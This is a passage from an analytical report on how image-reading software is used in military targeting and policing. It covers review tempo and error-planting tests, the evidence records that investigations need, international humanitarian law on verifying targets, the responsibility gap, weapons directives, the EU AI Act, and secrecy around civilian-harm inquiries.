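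Such tests can also make people too ready to raise an alarm. Chen and Howe compared planted cases with the usual practice of two readers per mammogram, using simplified images and student-age volunteers. Planted cases led to more correct detections but also more false alarms, with no convincing gain in the ability to tell abnormal images from normal ones. In targeting, a false alarm usually means another look or a delayed strike, which is often acceptable.

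The strongest reason to plant errors may be to measure how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 21% and 40%, which would give a military the figure it lacks for the calculation above. Adding one planted case to every five real ones would cut the time reviewers have for each case from 29 minutes to 24, or from 72 seconds to 60. The system would also have to remove planted targets reliably before anyone could assign a weapon to them.

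Evidence on using two reviewers is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second searcher reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it did not. At Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian service, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a third reads it if they disagree. Two targeting reviewers should also work separately, ideally with different sources, one checking recent images and the other checking who uses the building. With a fixed number of staff, using two reviewers per target halves the time for each review, to about 14 minutes at 1,000 targets a day or 36 seconds at 1,000 an hour.

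The case for limiting tempo rests more on arithmetic and law than on experiments. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that software removes delays that give people time to verify, doubt and make legal judgements. But in experiments where people searched for rare targets, making them wait before answering did not solve the problem of missed targets. A limit therefore helps most if reviewers have a specific task to do in the added time, such as opening a second source. If 20 reviewers each had to spend at least 15 minutes on each target, the system would release no more than 80 targets an hour, and a commander who wanted more would have to add reviewers.

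The cases suggest that noticing a problem is often not enough to stop a strike, though no experiment described here tests what happens when a reviewer has the power to stop one. In both Uruzgan and Minab, the people who wanted to go ahead could do so without resolving a known doubt. After Kabul, Said recommended giving someone in the strike cell the job of challenging the others' assumptions. That person would need the power to block the launch until someone answers the objection with new evidence, and protection from punishment for stops that prove unnecessary. A military could test this power by planting errors in simulated strikes and counting how many of the resulting objections stop the strike.

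## Who is responsible when a reading is wrong

After a mistaken strike or arrest, investigators rely heavily on what the system recorded to work out who made the mistake. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, crew members said the plane had been descending towards the ship, but the ship's own data showed that it had been climbing. Without that data, investigators would have had only the crew's memories.

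### The record an investigator needs

For software that reads images, a useful record has at least six parts:

| Item | What an investigator can check with it |
|---|---|
| Original image, with its date and metadata | Whether the mistake was visible at all |
| Model version | Whether the same software repeats the mistake on the same image |
| Score and threshold | How close the software came to dropping the detection |
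| List or sample of discarded images | Whether contrary evidence existed but never reached a person |
| Reviewer's screen, and how long it was open | What the reviewer could have noticed |
| Name of the person who approved, and any warnings that person saw | Who accepted which risk |

It is easy to lose track of which model version produced a reading. Engineers retrained Maven's models overnight during the war in Ukraine, so a test on today's version may give a different score from the one an analyst saw last month. A language model can also word its answer differently each time, so the system has to save the original answer. As officials have described it, NGA's "machine-generated" label wouldn't record the model version or save the answer.

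One missing item can make it impossible to assign fault. In an invented case, a missile hits a clinic that the target database lists as a weapons store. Investigators have the database entry, the detector's score of 0.81 against a threshold of 0.75, and the name of the commander who approved the strike. They also have a satellite image from the week before that shows ambulances in the yard. They know that the analyst had the file open for 50 seconds. The analyst's screen normally shows one picture, a list of the other pictures on file and any warnings, but the system didn't save a copy of it. At least four explanations fit:

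- The analyst had the new picture on the screen and overlooked the ambulances.
- The database keeper never added the new picture to the file, so the analyst saw one from a year earlier.
- The new picture was on file, but the supplier's software opened the oldest one and gave no warning.
- The screen showed a warning that the picture was old, but the commander had told analysts to ignore such warnings.

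Each of the four can blame another, and nothing in the record contradicts any of them. A saved copy of the screen would probably settle the dispute. Storage is a poor excuse for not keeping such copies. Saving five 2-megabyte copies for each of 1,000 targets a day would take up 10 gigabytes, less than a fifth of what one drone camera sends in a day at 5 megabits per second.

How long a file was open is weaker evidence. An analyst who had a file open for 50 seconds may have spent 40 of them answering a colleague, and staff who know about the timer may leave files open to look careful.

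### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires both those who plan an attack and those who decide on it to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats this duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

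"Feasible" means practicable with the time, information and equipment available. A crew that sees a missile launcher preparing to fire may have two minutes to check it, while planners who have had a building on a list for years can compare it with a recent image. In a case of the second kind, Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that the military could have identified the school because journalists did so from open sources.

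Lawyers judge a decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, including information the commander should have obtained. They disagree about how far an honest mistake excuses a strike. Just Security describes the rule against attacking civilian objects as objective, so a school is an unlawful target whatever the planners believed. In the American version, a reasonable belief held in good faith excuses the strike. The difference matters less if the planners skipped a feasible check, because skipping it is a separate breach of Article 57 and makes their belief harder to call reasonable.

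### When the commander sees only a summary

Suppose a commander reads "missile launcher, confidence 0.9, two sources" and has no picture. Commanders have always relied on other people's reports and cannot be expected to study every image behind 1,000 targets, but they remain responsible for judging how reliable those reports are. Völkerrechtsblog cites a report on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, prepared for the UN war-crimes tribunal, which concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence.

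The article argues that this duty now extends to the software, and that a final human check isn't enough if poorly tested software shaped what the person saw. Courts don't seem to have settled the point, but it follows from the older rule. A commander who relied on an informant without asking about the informant's record would look careless, and the same should apply to one who relies on a detector without asking how well it has performed.

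To rely reasonably on the summary, the commander would need to know how often such detections are right in this terrain, when the sensor took the image, and whether the two sources are independent. As the base-rate example showed, a detection scored 0.9 can have an 8% chance of being right. A commander who had time to ask about these things and could open the image with one click, but did neither, has a weak defence. If staff had wrongly assured the commander that the software had passed tests in that terrain, they bear more of the blame.

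Woodcock and Dorsey worry that the standard itself will shift. If every headquarters approves targets in a minute, a minute may start to look reasonable. They also argue that software makes it harder to trace who knew what. That is true of a system that merges reports without recording where they came from, but a system that saves the record described above could make tracing easier than it was with phone calls and paper files.

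Responsibility can depend as much on what an institution knew as on what one commander knew. Woodcock and Dorsey describe a Sky documentary in which a former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency says that internal rules required developed targets to be reviewed again every three to five years. According to the analyst, staff repeatedly warned that reviews were overdue, and leaders considered the level of target maintenance acceptable. If the analyst is right, the agency had good reason to expect errors like the one at Minab, even if no leader had heard of the school there.

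Criminal guilt requires more than a broken rule. Just Security says a conviction under the statute of the International Criminal Court would require intent and knowledge, so a mistake caused by an old database entry would fall well short. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) counts reckless violations as war crimes too. The difference could matter at Minab because, according to CNN's sources, commanders had ignored alerts about outdated data. Just Security's analysis, written before those reports, considered command responsibility unlikely without evidence of a specific warning. The alerts are some evidence of such a warning, but they concerned the age of the data, not the presence of a school.

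Just Security considers dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it, even if only through negligence. They would not have to prove intent to hit a school. But sources disagree on whether there was a duty. Just Security reads American doctrine as requiring officers to check that target data is current, while other accounts describe formal vetting as optional. The offence also covers only service members, so a civilian database keeper or a supplier's engineer could not be charged with it.

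### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the common view that people are responsible only for what they could foresee and control. The makers of a machine that learns from experience can't fully predict what it will do. If its operators can't either, then on this view neither group is responsible for the harm.

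Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies this to weapons that choose their own targets. Sparrow argues that a just war requires that someone can answer for wrongful deaths. It would be unfair to hold the programmers responsible if they had warned the army about the machine's limits, or the commander if no one could predict or control the machine's choices. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow therefore concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

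The weakest step is the one about the commander. An artillery officer can't predict where each shell will land but is still responsible for firing near a hospital. Similarly, a commander may not know which names on a list are wrong but can know that about 10% are, as Israeli officers said their army did with Lavender. A commander who decides to use the list anyway can be held responsible for the result. This reply works less well when nobody has measured the error rate. The commander is then at fault for acting without finding it out, but only if that was possible.

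Sparrow's argument also fits image-reading software less well than it fits autonomous weapons. Most detectors stop learning when engineers release them, so somebody chose to release each version, and with Maven an officer still approves the strike. The more common difficulty is that many people each contribute a little to the error, and each may have done roughly what colleagues do every day. For example, an analyst files a note in the wrong system, a database keeper never sees it, an engineer designs a screen without a date, and an officer trusts the screen.

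When a reading is wrong, investigators may blame whoever was closest to the strike. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An analyst with 72 seconds per target is in that position. Punishing the analyst would not change the pace or the screen design.

International law partly avoids the problem by holding the state responsible for everything its armed forces do. The state owes victims compensation for an unlawful attack even if they can't identify the guilty officer. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) gives examples of states paying. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian airliner after eight years of litigation. In 2026, the Dutch defence ministry offered an apology and compensation for an airstrike on a university building in Mosul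 a decade earlier.

When a state is held responsible, payments come from the national treasury, which gives an individual commander little reason to be careful. The state can also often decline to pay. Thompson and colleagues write that the Pentagon often reported few or no condolence payments, even when it had acknowledged the harm and Congress had provided the money. Holding institutions responsible therefore works best alongside discipline for individuals, and both depend on the evidence record.

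### Weapons rules and software that doesn't fire

Article 57 applies to an attack whatever tools the planners used. Most of the newer rules apply only to particular kinds of system, which often don't include image-reading software.

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets by itself. A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The definition of semi-autonomous systems also mentions software that identifies possible targets, points them out to operators or ranks the selected ones, which sounds much like Maven.

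But the directive excludes unarmed platforms and any system that isn't a weapon system, so it covers a detector on an armed drone but probably not the same detector on an unarmed surveillance drone. The Maven Smart System is harder to classify. The Pentagon's dictionary counts related equipment as part of a weapon system if the weapon needs it to be self-sufficient. Targeting software could arguably qualify, but a rocket launcher can fire without Maven. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, people still read the directive as being about drones and munitions.

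If the directive covered Maven, the Pentagon would have to test it under realistic conditions and give the relevant staff data sources they can audit. Those steps could produce a good part of the evidence record. Maven would still not need the special review by senior officials, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from it.

CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs weapons without further human intervention. This would close one gap but still leave out software that only recommends targets to an officer, which is how the Pentagon describes Maven today. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing categories instead.

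The directive's text may already be changing. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. That deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether a new version exists. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would prohibit using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This goes further than the directive by covering software that doesn't fire weapons. But the bill doesn't specify what such judgement involves, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes "appropriate" as a flexible term. A commander could claim that a 20-second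 check was appropriate, and the wording alone wouldn't be enough to refute the claim. NATO's principles for AI in defence, quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website, also apply beyond weapons and call for "clear human responsibility", but they are not a treaty.

The EU's AI Act covers a lot of software that reads images, but Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so if a company sells the same video-search program to an army and a police force, the Act can apply to the police but not to the army.

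Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, including those police use to search stored video by face. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. At least two competent people must separately confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police where the requirement is considered disproportionate under that law. Software that looks for guns or licence plates may not count as high-risk.

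On 21 November 2026, the states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on weapons that act without a person. They put off deciding whether it will be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), American and Russian opposition blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 98 states supported or were open to. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

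The experts' draft from December 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Read literally, this requires all three functions, so software that finds launchers in satellite images and sends an officer a list falls outside it. The same software could become part of a covered system if it sent coordinates directly to a missile battery that fired without human intervention.

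The draft also specifies that a system isn't excluded from the definition just because an operator sets the target's parameters. According to a United Nations transcript, the group clarified a related phrase in September 2026. If people choose a particular formation of tanks, the weapon attacks a group that they selected. If they choose only a class, such as "tanks", and the weapon selects which ones to attack, it remains within the definition. A Ukrainian drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked would probably fall outside the definition, while a drone sent to attack any truck in a valley would fall within it.

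Russia argued at the conference that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Many states disagree, but little besides existing law governs software that only recommends targets. Even a strict treaty based on this definition would not cover a process like the one at Minab, because people approved that target.

### What a defendant can learn

Someone arrested after a software match needs much the same record as a military investigator does, and often struggles to find out that software was involved. American prosecutors must hand over important evidence that favours the accused. But police commonly use a face match only as a lead, then rely on a witness who picks the suspect from a line-up. If the case file mentions only the witness, the defence may not know to ask about the match.

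Someone in Trevis Williams's position would want the original picture, any edits police made to it, and the full list of candidates with their scores. If another man on the list scored higher and fitted the witness's description better, that would be strong evidence for the defence. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to provide details of this kind, including the software's error rates. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow that ruling.

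Newer laws deal mainly with written reports. A 2025 Utah law requires police reports written with generative AI to carry a disclaimer, and requires the officer to certify that they have checked the report. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since 1 January 2026, also requires departments to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report. Departments must record who used the software and which audio or video the software drew on. The defence can then compare the draft with the signed report to see whether the officer corrected doubtful sentences.

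Keeping the draft is a real change from Axon's Draft One, which didn't save its original drafts, according to a July 2025 report by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. But neither law would help a driver find out why a plate reader flagged the car, since that reading happens before anyone writes a report.

In August 2025, the drafters of America's federal evidence rules proposed a rule that would help in some trials. If prosecutors presented a machine's output without an expert witness, the output would have to meet the reliability standards that apply to experts. The rule would matter when a jury hears about a face match, but much less when the match only led police to the suspect.

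English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. This is hard on defendants, because the police or the supplier usually hold the records that would show a fault. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice began asking whether to change the presumption, after faulty accounting software contributed to the wrongful convictions of hundreds of Post Office branch managers.

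Audit logs are more useful for detecting misuse by people than errors by the software. A typical log of plate searches records who searched, when, for which plate and the stated reason, so it can expose an officer who looks up the same woman's car every evening. But it usually doesn't show which plates the software misread or its confidence scores.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires fuller logs for systems that identify people remotely by their faces. The logs must include the time of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. Match scores are not on the list. The input must be saved only when there was a match, so an auditor may be able to study false matches but not the people the software failed to recognise.

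### Secrecy and unpublished inquiries

Militaries have good reasons to keep parts of the record secret. A sharp image reveals how much detail a satellite can capture, and its timestamp reveals when the satellite passes overhead. A target file may expose an informant. An opponent who knew a detector's threshold and had a copy of the model could repaint a decoy until it scored above the threshold, or a real launcher until it scored below.

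These reasons are weaker for other items. Iran already knows which building the missiles hit in Minab. Publishing the year of the image that planners used, or the number of minutes a reviewer had, would reveal little about a satellite. Investigators could also put the sensitive details in a classified annex and let an inspector from outside the chain of command read the whole annex. In American criminal trials, judges can allow unclassified summaries in place of secret documents. This protects the source, but the defence can't check the summary against the original.

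Suppliers want to protect their software from competitors, and police add that criminals could learn to evade it. A court can meet much of this concern by letting a defence expert test the software under an order not to disclose how it works. Testing is easier if the buyer insists on access to logs and old model versions before signing the contract. The memorandum of June 2026 may help with tracking versions because, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), nobody may modify an AI system that American forces depend on without prior approval. If officials keep records of those approvals, investigators can find out who accepted each change, and suppliers will find it harder to blame the military for updates they made on their own.

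Unpublished inquiries are harder to excuse. Besides the Minab report, Thompson and colleagues cite an American strike on a migrant detention centre in Yemen. More than a year later, the military had not released the results of its inquiry. A 2023 Pentagon instruction requires the department to publish information on civilian harm every quarter, but in May 2026 its inspector general found that the department may not be complying.

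Thompson and colleagues also report that the administration has scrapped its civilian-harm database. Without one, investigators may treat strikes that share a cause, such as an outdated map, as unrelated accidents. The Netherlands has announced that it will publish its assessments of civilian harm as it completes them, along with an annual report.
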